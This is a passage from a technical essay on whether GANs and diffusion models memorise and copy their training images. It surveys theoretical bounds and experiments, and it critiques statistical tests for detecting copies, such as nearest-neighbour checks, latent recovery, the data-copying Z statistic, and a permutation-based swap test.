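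A separate result covers training only the discriminator, against a model that already matches a uniform population. The best discriminator with limited slope would separate the training set from that population. The trained discriminator needs a time that grows faster than n^(1−2/d) to get close to the best one, and in high dimensions this bound is nearly proportional to n. The recommended stopping time grows only like n^(1/3), so there may be a long interval between that time and the point where the discriminator gets close to the best one. *Generalization and Memorization* (Yang and E, 2020) had already reported the same pattern in a simpler density model, where early stopping also gives good accuracy but the model eventually memorises its samples or diverges.

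The analysis has an obvious gap because it leaves out the generator. A density can fall at one face and rise at another without anything passing between them, and Yang and E themselves say that such updates "teleport mass". A real generator has to move each G(z) through the images in between, using parameters that all its samples share. A density can also form an arbitrarily narrow spike at every photograph, which a network of fixed size may be unable to do.

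Memorisation has been proved inevitable only for the simplified density model, and for GANs it remains a reasonable suspicion. The proof relies on the 2014 objective being convex as a function of the density, so that going downhill leads to the optimum. Sun and colleagues point out that this can fail when we move a finite set of samples instead, which is how their traps arise. Yang and E calculated that the sampling error in a real generator's gradient is also of order 1/√n, which suggests that the gap again grows like t/√n. They call that argument heuristic and leave a similar bound for moving samples as a conjecture. Yang and E's discriminator also keeps its random functions fixed, whereas a real one learns its own features and could become sharp around particular photographs much sooner.

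### What survives of "cannot copy"

A GAN generator can, in principle, copy its training examples. The best generator on a finite training set is one that reproduces that set, and a sharp enough discriminator can pass on a whole photograph in one gradient. But the generator can receive a photograph's details only once the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples depends on them. A linear discriminator trained on many photographs never reaches that point, and the noise in private training is meant to prevent this dependence. For an ordinary discriminator, whether this happens depends on the network and on how long training runs.

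But the optimum can't explain why GANs copy less than diffusion models, because an ideal denoiser also reproduces training examples. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares a large enough, fully optimised denoiser to a simple database of its training data. The difference has to come from how close each kind of training gets to that shared optimum.

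## What keeps training from reaching a copy of the data

Each training step corrects the generator only at the latent vectors in that step's batch. Even if a strong discriminator has led the generator to reproduce a training photograph for every one of those vectors, the generator copies reliably only if new latent vectors also produce training photographs. It has to learn to do this from a limited number of examples, and it may learn it badly.

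### Copying as a learning task

Nagarajan and colleagues took this view of memorisation in their 2018 workshop paper. They suppose that training has succeeded completely on a finite list of latent vectors, so that every vector on the list gives a near-copy of a photograph and each photograph has an equal share of the vectors. With 1,000 photographs and 9,000 vectors, nine vectors give near-copies of each photograph. They then ask how often a latent vector that is not on the list also gives a near-copy.

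The usual tool for such a question is uniform convergence. It would mean that, for every generator in some class, the share of copies on the list is close to the share over all latent vectors. Copying would then carry over to fresh vectors whichever generator training happened to pick. Theorem 2.1 shows that this guarantee fails when the list is short. Take a class of generators rich enough to memorise any training set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of list,

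$$\sup_{G}\left|\Pr_{z}[G(z)\text{ is a copy}]-\frac{\text{listed vectors that give a copy}}{m_{\text{latent}}}\right|=\Omega\!\left(\frac{m_{\text{data}}}{m_{\text{latent}}}\right)-O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m_{\text{latent}}}}\right)$$

Here m_data is the number of photographs, m_latent is the length of the list, and Ω and O hide constant factors. If we set those constants to 1 and δ to 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.09 for the example, which means that for some generator in the class, the rate of copying on the list differs from the true rate by about nine percentage points.

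The proof assigns a coin toss to each of the 9,000 latent vectors. If most of a photograph's nine coins come up heads, the photograph stays in the set. Otherwise it is replaced by a slightly different one, just far enough away that it no longer counts as a copy of the original. The class also contains a generator that has memorised this altered set, with the same nine vectors producing each photograph or its replacement. Its copies of the original photographs match the heads better than chance, because the vectors for each photograph kept have at least one more head than tails. When a class can fit random coin tosses this well, some of its generators must behave differently on the listed vectors than on others.

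But the theorem concerns the worst generator in the class. It shows that copying isn't guaranteed to carry over to fresh vectors, but the generator that training produces may still copy on them. The bound also stops being informative as the list grows. With the constants at 1, the subtracted term exceeds the other once the list is longer than about m_data²/3, or about 330,000 vectors for 1,000 photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that, under a different condition, a longer list guarantees copies over a larger part of the latent space.

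One argument is that learning to make realistic new images takes far fewer latent vectors than learning to copy the training set, because the number required need not grow with the size of the set. This is plausible, but the proof uses a very crude definition of realism, in which an image counts as realistic if a numerical summary of it is not too large. The proof also relies on an expectation that making realistic images requires a smaller class of generators than copying does.

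Their toy experiment is easier to interpret. They fixed a list of latent vectors, trained a GAN on seven regularly arranged points until every listed vector produced one of the seven, and then gave it new vectors. With a short list, the outputs from the new vectors formed a single blob over all seven points. With longer lists the blob became a ring, and with about 50,000 vectors, or several thousand per point, the outputs fell on the seven points. They scaled this ratio up to estimate that memorising 50,000 images would take on the order of 10⁸ latent vectors.

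The estimate extends a result for seven points to 50,000 images, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain. The theorem doesn't support it either, because its bound for seven points reaches only about 16 vectors. And 10⁸ vectors is not many for a large GAN. A training run that draws 2,048 new latent vectors per step passes that number after about 49,000 steps. Drawing the vectors isn't enough, though, because the estimate assumes that the generator has already learned to produce a copy from each one. The estimate therefore describes how hard it is to spread copying across the latent space once copying has begun, but doesn't explain why large GANs don't start copying.

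### Whether to fix the latent vectors

To prevent copying, Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommended either not training a large generator for too long on fresh latent vectors, or training it for any length of time on a fixed list that isn't too large. However, *When do GANs replicate?* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that achieved memorisation by fixing the latent vectors, which raises the question of how the same measure can both prevent copying and cause it.

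*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* trained a GAN on 12,800 images with exactly 12,800 fixed latent vectors, and found copies at those same vectors. The average pixel-wise distance from a generated CIFAR-10 image to its nearest training image was 4.9 with batches of 3,200 and 28.3 with batches of 50, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Nagarajan and colleagues tested fresh vectors instead, and found that training on a short list of vectors gave a blob. The two findings are compatible, because a generator can reproduce training images at the vectors it was trained on and still produce something new at all others.

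The two studies may also disagree about batch size because they looked for copies at different latent vectors. In the fixed-latent study, larger batches led to closer copies. In Nagarajan and colleagues' preliminary runs, larger generator batches led to less copying on fresh vectors, though the results varied a good deal between runs.

The fixed-latent study also comes close to testing the learning-task view directly. One of its experiments added random noise to each fixed vector at every step, so the generator had to map a cloud of latent vectors to each image. After the same number of training steps, the average distance rose from 4.9 to 34.4 for CIFAR-10 and from 6.4 to 35.6 for small face images. For house numbers, which are simpler, it rose only from 1.6 to 6.1.

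Copying was still possible with the noise. In the study's 512 dimensions, two random latent vectors lie about 32 apart, while the noise shifts a vector by about 16 and almost never towards another vector. The clouds of noisy vectors therefore hardly overlap, and a generator could have mapped each cloud to its own training image. The generators did not learn to do this in the time available, as we would expect if copying over a region is harder than copying at a point. But they also made poor images, so they may just have needed more training.

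A generator can copy a training image when given new latent vectors if that image takes up enough of the latent space. *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018) describes a generator trained on fixed pairs of latent vectors and images, without a discriminator. A single picture of a four made up half of its training data, and the generator often reproduced that picture when given new latent vectors.

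Fixing the latent vectors is therefore a doubtful safeguard. It may keep copies out of fresh samples, but it also makes the generator more likely to store the training set at those vectors, and anyone who obtained them could recover the images. Nagarajan and colleagues left testing whether the advice helps in full-sized GANs to future work.

### Isolated points and a continuous generator

Geometry also prevents a generator from outputting only its training examples. A generator network is a continuous function, so a small change in the latent vector z makes only a small change in G(z). The latent vectors usually come from a normal distribution, which covers one connected space. A continuous function can't turn a connected space into separate pieces, and a training set is a collection of separate points.

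For example, suppose the training set is the two numbers 0 and 1, the latent vector is a single number z from a standard normal distribution, and the generator's slope is at most L. The output has to climb from 0 to 1 somewhere, which takes a stretch of z at least 1/L long. If the generator is to produce 0 and 1 equally often, the climb must be in the middle of the distribution, where the density is about 0.399. The chance that a sample falls between the two training examples is then at least about 0.399/L, which is 4% for L = 10 and 0.4% for L = 100.

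So the generator can't copy perfectly, but with L = 10 it can still produce exact copies 96% of the time. It can also put the climb where few latent samples fall. If the climb runs from z = 3 to z = 3.1, only 0.04% of samples fall in between, but the value 1 then appears in only 0.1% of samples. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh, 2018) describes this trade-off for images, where a generator can produce fewer stray samples by dropping part of the data.

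They also conclude that a GAN with one generator "can not memorize the dataset", because it can't produce a distribution on separate points. That is true only if memorising means producing nothing but training examples. They add that a network could memorise if each example had its own chosen latent vector, but say GANs don't work that way. Two years later, the fixed-latent study trained a GAN with a similar setup, and its generator copied training examples.

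*Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that a continuous generator never matches disconnected data exactly, whatever the learning algorithm. But in the example with 0 and 1, we can make the error as small as we like by making the generator steeper.

For a useful answer we need to know how large the error must be. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, give a bound. Let the data lie on two equally likely pieces a distance D apart, and let the generator produce both equally often. The share α of its samples that land on the data then satisfies

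$$\alpha+\frac{D}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,L}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2)^2}{2}\right)\le 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. For D = 1 and L = 10 this again gives about 96%. The bound holds for normal latent vectors with any number of dimensions. Among all ways of dividing a normal distribution into two parts of given sizes, a flat cut has the smallest boundary, and a flat cut reduces the problem to a single dimension.

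A training set has many more than two points, so its copies would need many more boundaries. Tanielian and colleagues extend the bound to M pieces, each with an equal share of the latent space. If a generator covers all the pieces, α is at most

$$\frac{1+x^2}{x^2}\,e^{-\varepsilon^2/2}\,e^{-\varepsilon x},\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{D}{2L},\qquad x=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1M\right)$$

For 50,000 training images, x is about 4.1. At most 86% of samples can be exact copies when D/L is 0.1, and at most 12% when D/L is 1. When D/L is 0.01, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Tanielian and colleagues expect the bound to be loose, so the true limits may be stricter.

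The strength of this obstacle therefore depends on how steep the generator can become. Large generators such as BigGAN use spectral normalisation, which limits how steep each layer can be and should make copying harder. A test for copies also allows some distance from the training image, which makes copying easier because the generator has a smaller gap to cross.

Slopes also explain why copying at fixed vectors is comparatively easy. The listed vectors are about 32 apart, so a generator could in principle produce a different training image at each one with a gentle slope, changing by only about D over a distance of 32. A fresh vector also lies about 32 from every listed vector, so the output there can be something else. To produce copies at nearly all fresh vectors, the generator would need to hold each image constant over a large region and then change abruptly.

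Continuity also limits how well a generator can match the real population. No gradual path of believable pictures leads from a bird to a cat, so a generator that covers both must produce some unconvincing images in between. The real population probably has far fewer separate pieces than there are training photographs, so copying the training set is harder than matching the population. But the in-between images aren't necessarily good new ones. Tanielian and colleagues treat them as errors and remove them by rejecting latent vectors where the generator's output changes fastest. On a generator that had nearly memorised its training set, the same filter would leave mostly copies.

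In practice, continuity doesn't prevent copying, since ordinary continuous generators do copy when the training set is small enough, as Feng and colleagues found.

### When the discriminator overfits

The discriminator may also stop giving useful feedback before the generator gets near a copy. The best-known case is BigGAN, a large image generator introduced in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). The paper found that the discriminator was nearly perfect on training images but close to chance on held-out ones, labelling about half of these real images as generated.

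The discriminator's accuracy of about 50% on held-out images is odd. A discriminator that only recognised its training images would label every held-out image as generated and score 0%, while one that had learned what real images look like would score near 100%. A result near 50% suggests that the discriminator's outputs for unseen images were close to arbitrary, which the objective for a finite training set allows.

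BigGAN suggests that an overfitted discriminator doesn't automatically make the generator copy. Its discriminator overfitted, but when the BigGAN paper compared generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training set to check for copying, the two looked distinctly different. A discriminator can recognise a training image from a few telltale details, so high accuracy doesn't show that its output peaks around that image in a way that would pull a generated sample onto it.

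With little data, an overfitted discriminator can ruin training. As the discriminator overfits, its feedback to the generator becomes meaningless, and the generated images get worse as training continues. StyleGAN2-ADA, a 2020 GAN for small training sets, was designed to prevent this. It randomly alters the images before the discriminator scores them, which makes individual training images harder to recognise. Someone who trains a GAN without these alterations and keeps the version with the best images will probably stop before any copies appear.

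Feng and colleagues saw a similar gap between copying and good quality when they varied the size of the training set and asked people to rate the generated images. In three of their six combinations of GAN and dataset, ratings were high for the smallest sets, which the generator copied. Ratings fell for medium-sized sets and rose again for larger ones. The medium-sized sets had too many images for the generator to copy but too few for it to learn the population well. The other three combinations showed only one half of this pattern.

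Some practitioners have conjectured that the generator circles each training example without reaching it. They suggest that the discriminator learns a fuzzy region around each real image. As the generator moves towards the image, the discriminator adjusts and pushes it away, and the region gradually shrinks. Because the generator keeps moving among real images, and because neural networks tend to learn simple functions, it learns something general even though the training objective rewards copying. This is a guess about how large GANs behave, and no experiment supports it.

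In a very small GAN we can calculate the circling exactly. Let the only training example be the number 0, let the generator output a single number g whatever the latent vector, and let the discriminator's score be w·x. The discriminator raises the real score minus the generated one, which is −wg, and the generator lowers it. With small steps,

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-g$$

If g starts at 1 and w at 0, then g = cos t. The output reaches the training example at t = π/2, but the discriminator's slope is steepest then, so the output overshoots to −1 and comes back. It repeatedly passes through an exact copy of the example without settling there.

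Many GANs penalise steep discriminators to keep training stable. If we add such a penalty here, the second equation becomes dw/dt = −g − cw for some positive c, and g converges to 0, an exact copy, instead of circling. Real GANs have many training examples and far more complicated discriminators, but this simple case makes it unlikely that circling alone explains why stable modern GANs rarely copy their data.

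The fixed-latent study proposes a related explanation based on randomness. Early in training, the real and generated distributions differ so much that the random choice of batch hardly matters. Later the difference is so small that the randomness dominates, and the discriminator picks up superficial differences that happen to appear in the current batch. This would explain why larger batches produced closer copies in the study, which offers the explanation only as an intuition.

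### Good images first, copies later

Even if nothing prevents training from reaching a copy of the data, it may end too soon to get there. Since 2025, researchers have measured this carefully in diffusion models, which also reproduce their training set at the optimum.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a sample as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models began to produce good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. The two times coincide at around 330 images, so there is a period when the model makes good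 faces and no copies only if the training set is larger than that.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportionality in much larger models, for text as well as images. They trained models with about half a billion parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest subset (16,384 images) to 100% for smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest subset as the errors on training and held-out images began to diverge, the model produced no copies and its image quality was at its best.

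Favero and colleagues use a simplified model of learning to explain why copying takes longer with more data. To reproduce one photograph, a diffusion model has to learn a small correction that applies only close to that photograph and points towards it. With n photographs in the training set, each contributes only 1/n of the training loss, so the time needed to learn its correction grows in proportion to n. All the photographs together contribute to learning the broad shape of the data, so the time needed to learn that shape doesn't depend on n.

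Bonnaire and colleagues derived a similar separation of times for a network with a first layer of fixed random functions. Yang and E had already used such functions in their simplified GAN, where the recommended stopping time grew only as the cube root of n.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the proportionality on CIFAR-10 and consider why large diffusion models don't copy "largely resolved". The timing looks well established, but its cause is less clear. In Marion and Wu's experiments, with batches of 16 to 128 images, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation began. Memorisation therefore began after a roughly fixed number of passes through the data, as if repetition caused it. However, when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step as a check, the number of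 passes before copying grew in proportion to the size of the set, so repetition can't be the explanation. The two groups used different training algorithms and batch sizes, which may explain the discrepancy.

Copying also begins gradually. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models reproduce common examples before rare ones, and parts of examples before whole ones. Even if training stops before the first copies appear, the model may still have the subtler bias towards the training set that Garnier-Brun and colleagues found. Larger models started to copy sooner in Marion and Wu's experiments and in those of Bonnaire and colleagues, so a stopping time that is safe for one model may be too late for a larger one.

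The idea that models generalise for a period before they memorise has since spread to other fields. Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, present it to physicists as an explanation of why generative models don't memorise.

There is much less evidence for GANs. Bonnaire and colleagues expect their result to hold for other models that learn a score, meaning the direction in which the data become denser, but a GAN doesn't learn one directly. A diffusion model also has a fixed loss, and further training usually brings it closer to the optimum and therefore to copying. A GAN generator's loss changes whenever the discriminator does, so further training may lead to circling or collapse instead.

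In diffusion models, the errors on training and held-out images diverge some time before copies appear. BigGAN's discriminator already had an extreme gap of this kind, but its generator showed no sign of copying. To find out whether copies eventually follow such a gap in GANs too, someone would have to train one design on training sets of several sizes, continue well past the point of best quality, and count the copies generated from fresh latent vectors throughout.

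## How copying is measured, and how the tests mislead

To count copies, we have to choose how to measure the distance between two images and decide how small it must be for us to call one a copy of the other. We also need to know how many close matches would turn up by chance, since some unrelated people look alike.

### Looking up the nearest training image

The oldest check is the one Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. They printed randomly drawn samples beside the closest training image to each, so that readers could judge whether the two looked too similar.

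"Closest" usually refers to pixel distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. This distance can be very different from how similar two images look to people. If a black-and-white checkerboard with one square per pixel is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value flips between 0 and 1. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, the distance is then √3072, or about 55, the largest possible. A plain mid-grey image is only about 28 away from the original checkerboard.

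The same problem occurs with photographs, even though they are smoother than checkerboards. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cropped a 28-by-28-pixel window from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels and searched the original crops for the nearest match. Shifting the window by two pixels hardly changed the picture, but the nearest match could be a crop from a different training image. A generator that stores shifted training images could therefore pass this nearest-neighbour check.

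*Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* showed that the search also fails when a face is mirrored. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives the example of a generator that puts a colour filter over its training images. Anyone could see the copying, but the pixel distances would be large.

A printed figure also has room for only a few samples. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, point out that finding no close neighbours for a few samples doesn't rule out memorisation. They found that figures in several published papers included samples very similar to training images.

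Researchers often compare images by the features that a second neural network computes from them, which change less than pixel values do when an image shifts by a few pixels. But these features may describe the wrong things. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) examined Inception, an image classifier whose features are usually used to score generators. For face photographs, the parts of the image that most affected the score were typically outside the face.

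Comparing features can also make it hard to tell a copy from a lookalike. Majhi and Bagchi compared 2,541 real images using SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images. The closest 1% of pairs had distances up to 1.04 times the smallest distance. When distance was measured in pixels, the closest 1% had distances up to 3.6 times the smallest. SSCD therefore leaves very little room for a threshold between near-duplicates and everything else.

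They also tested Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text. A caption such as "red lighthouse by the sea" produces red lighthouses whether or not the model has memorised a particular photograph of one. They compared how similar each generated image was to its source photograph with how similar it was to random photographs. By this measure, 596 of 2,365 control images looked memorised, although none were.

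Pixel distance has the opposite weakness and can miss copies. Of 1,826 images that Majhi and Bagchi generated from prompts known to trigger memorised images, only 39 were copies by pixel distance. Many others reproduced the layout of a training image, which SSCD could detect. No single distance catches every kind of copy without also catching lookalikes, so a copy rate is meaningful only if the distance used to measure it is stated.

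### Counting samples below a threshold

A thresholded copy rate replaces the reader's judgement with a rule. We generate, say, 500 images and count how many lie within a fixed distance of at least one training image.

Whether a test finds copying can depend heavily on the threshold. On six borderline models, Majhi and Bagchi tried thresholds from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical spacing between real images, instead of their usual 0.25. This changed the result of a significance test, described below, for three of them. The tightest threshold missed a diffusion model whose samples were about one-fifth copies, and the loosest flagged two models that made almost no copies.

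Using the same distance threshold for plain and detailed images can also make new images look like copies, because a new picture of a clear sky is close to many other pictures of clear skies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* therefore compared a sample's distance to a training image with its typical distance to other nearby training images. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* recommends this calibrated distance over several automatic scores, although it takes manual work and tuning. The calibrated distance could still miss an image assembled from parts of several training images.

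Bonnaire and colleagues count a generated image as a copy if it is much closer to its nearest training image than to its second-nearest. This avoids setting a fixed distance, but it misses a perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both. Duplicated photographs are also the kind a model is most likely to memorise.

*PRIVET* (2025) derives the cutoff for copying from the data. It measures how close training images are to one another and fits an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for the smallest values in a large sample, to those distances. Generated images that are closer to training images than this distribution predicts are evidence of leakage. The result still depends on the choice of image representation, so a good score does not rule out leakage.

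Any count of copies can miss rare ones. The diffusion model that produced 4 copies in 50,000 samples would have only a 4% chance of producing any in 500. If we find no copies among 500 samples, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. At that rate, a million samples would contain about 6,000 copies.

### Searching for the latent vector

We can also start from a real photograph and ask how closely the generator can reproduce it. Latent recovery searches for the latent vector whose output is nearest to a given image y:

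$$z^*(y)=\arg\min_z \lVert G(z)-y\rVert^2$$

The search starts from a random z and follows the gradient of this error through the generator, whose parameters stay fixed. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* used an optimiser that typically needed about 50 steps. It then compared the errors for training images with those for held-out images, using the gap between the two medians:

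$$\text{gap}=\frac{\text{median error on held-out images}-\text{median error on training images}}{\text{median error on held-out images}}$$

A gap near zero means the generator reproduces both groups equally well. The paper also applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions of errors, and counted a p-value below 1% as overfitting.

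The paper tested the method on generators that were bound to memorise. These were trained to reconstruct each training face from a fixed latent vector. With 128 training faces, the median error was 0.0010 for those faces and 0.0330 for held-out ones, a gap of 97%. The gap fell to 17.5% with 8,192 faces and 3.7% with 26,000. The test detected the 17.5% gap but not the 3.7% one.

The search for a latent vector that reproduces a given image can fail even when a good one exists. Running the search on the generator's own samples tests for this, because each sample has a latent vector that reproduces it exactly. For one GAN, the search succeeded on about two-thirds of its samples, and on 96% or more when the researchers allowed ten restarts. For another GAN, trained on bedroom images, the search could not exactly recover any of its samples, so the researchers left such networks out of the analysis.

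The median is also insensitive to a small number of memorised images. If a generator had memorised 100 of its 26,000 training faces, the median would barely move and the cumulative distribution of errors would shift by at most 0.4 percentage points, even though the privacy of those 100 people could be compromised.

Finding a latent vector that reproduces a training image doesn't show how often the generator would produce that image. Latent vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions nearly always have a length close to 10. Unless we restrict the search, it may end at a vector of length 30, which ordinary sampling would almost never produce. Latent recovery also needs access to the generator, and it usually relies on pixel distance, so it can miss copying by a generator that has stored only mirrored versions of its training images.

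### Ranking the distances

Meehan and colleagues designed their data-copying test to use only samples. It compares how far generated images and held-out real images lie from the training set. If a generator copies, its images should lie closer to the training set than the held-out images do.

For each generated or held-out image, we find the distance to its nearest training image. We then compare every generated image with every held-out image and count the pairs in which the generated one has the larger distance, a count called U. If the generated distances are 3 and 5 and the held-out distances are 4 and 6, U is 1, because the generated distance is larger in only one of the four pairs (5 and 4).

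A quicker way to compute U is to sort all the distances together, add up the ranks of the generated images' distances, and subtract n_g(n_g + 1)/2, where n_g is the number of generated images.

The null hypothesis is that a generated image is equally likely to be nearer to or farther from the training set than a held-out one. With n_h held-out images, U should then be about n_g n_h/2, and the standardised statistic is

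$$Z_U=\frac{U-n_gn_h/2}{\sqrt{n_gn_h(n_g+n_h+1)/12}}$$

With 500 generated and 200 held-out images, there are 100,000 pairs and the denominator is about 2,417. If the generated image is farther away in only 40% of pairs, Z_U is −4.1. Under the null hypothesis Z_U roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so Meehan and colleagues take a strongly negative value as a sign of copying and a strongly positive one as a sign that the model fits poorly.

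A single score can hide copying if a generator copies in one region and makes bad images in another. For one model of handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues found a Z_U of −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another. They therefore divide the space of images into cells by clustering the training images, and compute Z_U in each cell. The overall score, C_T, is an average weighted by the share of held-out images in each cell:

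$$C_T=\frac{\sum_{\pi}P_n(\pi)\,Z_U(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi}P_n(\pi)}$$

Here π is a cell, P_n(π) is its share of the held-out images, and the sums leave out cells with too few generated images. Each cell needs around 20 images of each kind for the normal approximation to hold. With only 50 held-out images per category, Meehan and colleagues could use at most three cells.

The test still improves on an older one, which pools equal numbers of training and generated images and measures how often an image's nearest neighbour is of the same kind (training or generated). A good generator should score 50%, and a perfect copy of the training set should score 0%. But if the training set is larger than the generated sample, the older test can use only part of it, so the originals of many copies are missing. In an experiment on digits, the models that copied most scored closest to the ideal 50%.

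### A generator that never saw the data

Majhi and Bagchi object that a generator can get a strongly negative Z_U even if it never had access to the training set and so could not have copied it. They drew 200 training points and 200 held-out points from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions. In place of a trained generator, they drew 500 points from a narrower normal distribution, with standard deviation 0.7 instead of 1.

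Its Z_U was −9.8, which would be overwhelming evidence of copying (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻²³) under the interpretation Meehan and colleagues propose.

Points near the centre of the data are closer, on average, to other points. The average squared distance between two independent points from the population is 10 + 10 = 20. Between a point from the narrow generator and one from the population, it is 0.49 × 10 + 10 = 14.9. The generator's points were on average 1.77 from their nearest training point, while held-out points were 2.14 from theirs. But the generator's points were just as close to their nearest held-out point.

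More data makes the error worse. With the same training set but ten times as many generated and held-out points, we would expect Z_U to be about −31. Majhi and Bagchi prove that whenever a generator's samples tend to lie nearer the training set than held-out points do, for whatever reason, the test's probability of rejecting approaches 1 as the data grows.

The data-copying test is still valid for its stated null hypothesis. It correctly detects that the narrow generator's samples are more likely than held-out points to be close to the training set. But this result doesn't show that the generator copied. Meehan and colleagues distinguish copying from producing too many samples in one region, but their statistic responds to both.

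*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* found the same problem in trained models. It computed C_T for models trained on CIFAR-10, then recomputed it with the training images replaced by test images, which the models could not have memorised. The scores hardly changed. This suggests C_T was mostly measuring something other than copying, probably the loss of variety within each part of the data.

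GAN users often create this loss of variety on purpose, by drawing only latent vectors near the centre of their distribution to get cleaner images. The test can also miss copying. Majhi and Bagchi found that one GAN's samples were so far from all real images that Z_U would have averaged about +14 however one divided the real images into training and held-out sets. Such a GAN could make some copies and still get a positive score.

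### Relabelling the real images

To correct for this, Majhi and Bagchi ask whether the generator favours its own training images over other images from the same source. Their swap test works like this:

1. Collect the generated samples, the training images and an equal number of held-out images.
2. Choose a statistic that measures how much the samples favour the training images, and compute it.
3. Put all the real images together, assign the labels "training" and "held-out" at random in equal numbers, and compute the statistic again.
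4. Repeat step 3 many times, and see how often a random labelling gives a value at least as high as the true one.

If k of B random labellings reach the true value, the p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + B). If the held-out images are a random split and the generator doesn't depend on which images it trained on, the true labelling is one more random draw, so a p-value of 5% or less comes up at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic and any number of images, without a normal approximation.

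For the Gaussian example, Majhi and Bagchi used the share of samples whose nearest real point was a training point, with 1,999 relabellings. The results for four generators were:

| Generator | Average distance to nearest training point | Z_U | Swap test p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, never saw the data | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, never saw the data | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
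| Standard deviation 1.3, never saw the data | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, with a fifth of samples copied | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

For the narrow generator, about 1,820 of the 1,999 random labellings gave a value at least as high as the true labelling did, so there was no sign of bias towards its training points. For the generator that did copy, none did, which gives the smallest p-value possible with 1,999 relabellings. Judged by Z_U alone, the narrow generator seems to copy much more than the one that actually did.

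The training and held-out sets should be the same size. If the training set is four times larger, about 80% of samples will be nearest to a training image by chance. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) warns of the same bias in comparing the distances themselves after the common 80/20 split. The larger set is denser, so its nearest member is usually closer.

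A small p-value shows that the samples depend on which images the generator trained on, but not that any sample is a copy. A generator that has overfitted without copying can also produce samples biased towards its training set. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 trained models that made almost no copies. With the nearest-neighbour share as the statistic, the swap test rejected the null hypothesis for seven of them. Those rejections may well have correctly detected overfitting, but they would be false alarms if the test were used to detect copying.

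To isolate copying, the statistic must depend only on near-duplicate distances. The simplest choice is the number of samples within the copy threshold of a training image minus the number within that threshold of a held-out image. With this difference as the statistic, the swap test rejected on none of the 24 models and still detected all four models that copied heavily.

The restricted count is also better at detecting a few copies. Majhi and Bagchi took a model that made no copies and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy training images. With ten copies, the count detected the copying in every trial, while the nearest-neighbour share needed about 50 to do so reliably. Ten copies raise the expected share only from 50% to 51%, well within chance variation, but ten near-duplicates stand out because we would otherwise expect almost none.

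Majhi and Bagchi recommend a more elaborate statistic that combines all distances up to the threshold. It draws a ball around every sample and every real image and counts the separate regions where they overlap. On the 24 models, it was no better than the simple count at avoiding false alarms, but it was less sensitive to the choice of threshold. It can also estimate how many different images a model has copied. In an artificial test, one set of samples copied 100 images once each and another copied five images 20 times each. The nearest-neighbour share was identical for both, but the new count was 92 for the first set and 10 for the second.

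The swap test requires a random split between training and held-out images. If all the training photographs were taken indoors and all the held-out ones outdoors, a generator that made only new indoor faces would produce images closer to the training set, and the test would reject its null hypothesis even though nothing had been copied. The split matters in less obvious cases too. For a diffusion model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour share gave a p-value of 0.016 against the dataset's standard test images, but 0.77 against images held out at random.

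The safest approach is to set some images aside at random before training. Majhi and Bagchi could not do this for Stable Diffusion because other people had already trained it. Instead, they drew comparison images at random from a pool of training images that the model had not memorised. One of their checks suggested that these images did not match the memorised ones well enough for the test to be exact. Even with a perfect split, the swap test can't detect a recoloured copy if the chosen distance measure doesn't place it close to the original.

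### Leaving one image out

The swap test compares groups of images. To find out whether a model has memorised one particular image, van den Burg and Williams compare how likely the image is under models trained with it and without it:

$$M_i=\log P(x_i\mid \text{all } n \text{ images})-\log P(x_i\mid \text{all images except } x_i)$$

Each P is an average over repeated training runs, because training involves chance. A score of 0 means that including the image in training made no difference to how likely it was, and a score of 10 means that including it made it about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely. This is close to asking whether Lisa would have painted the same picture without seeing Mona's.

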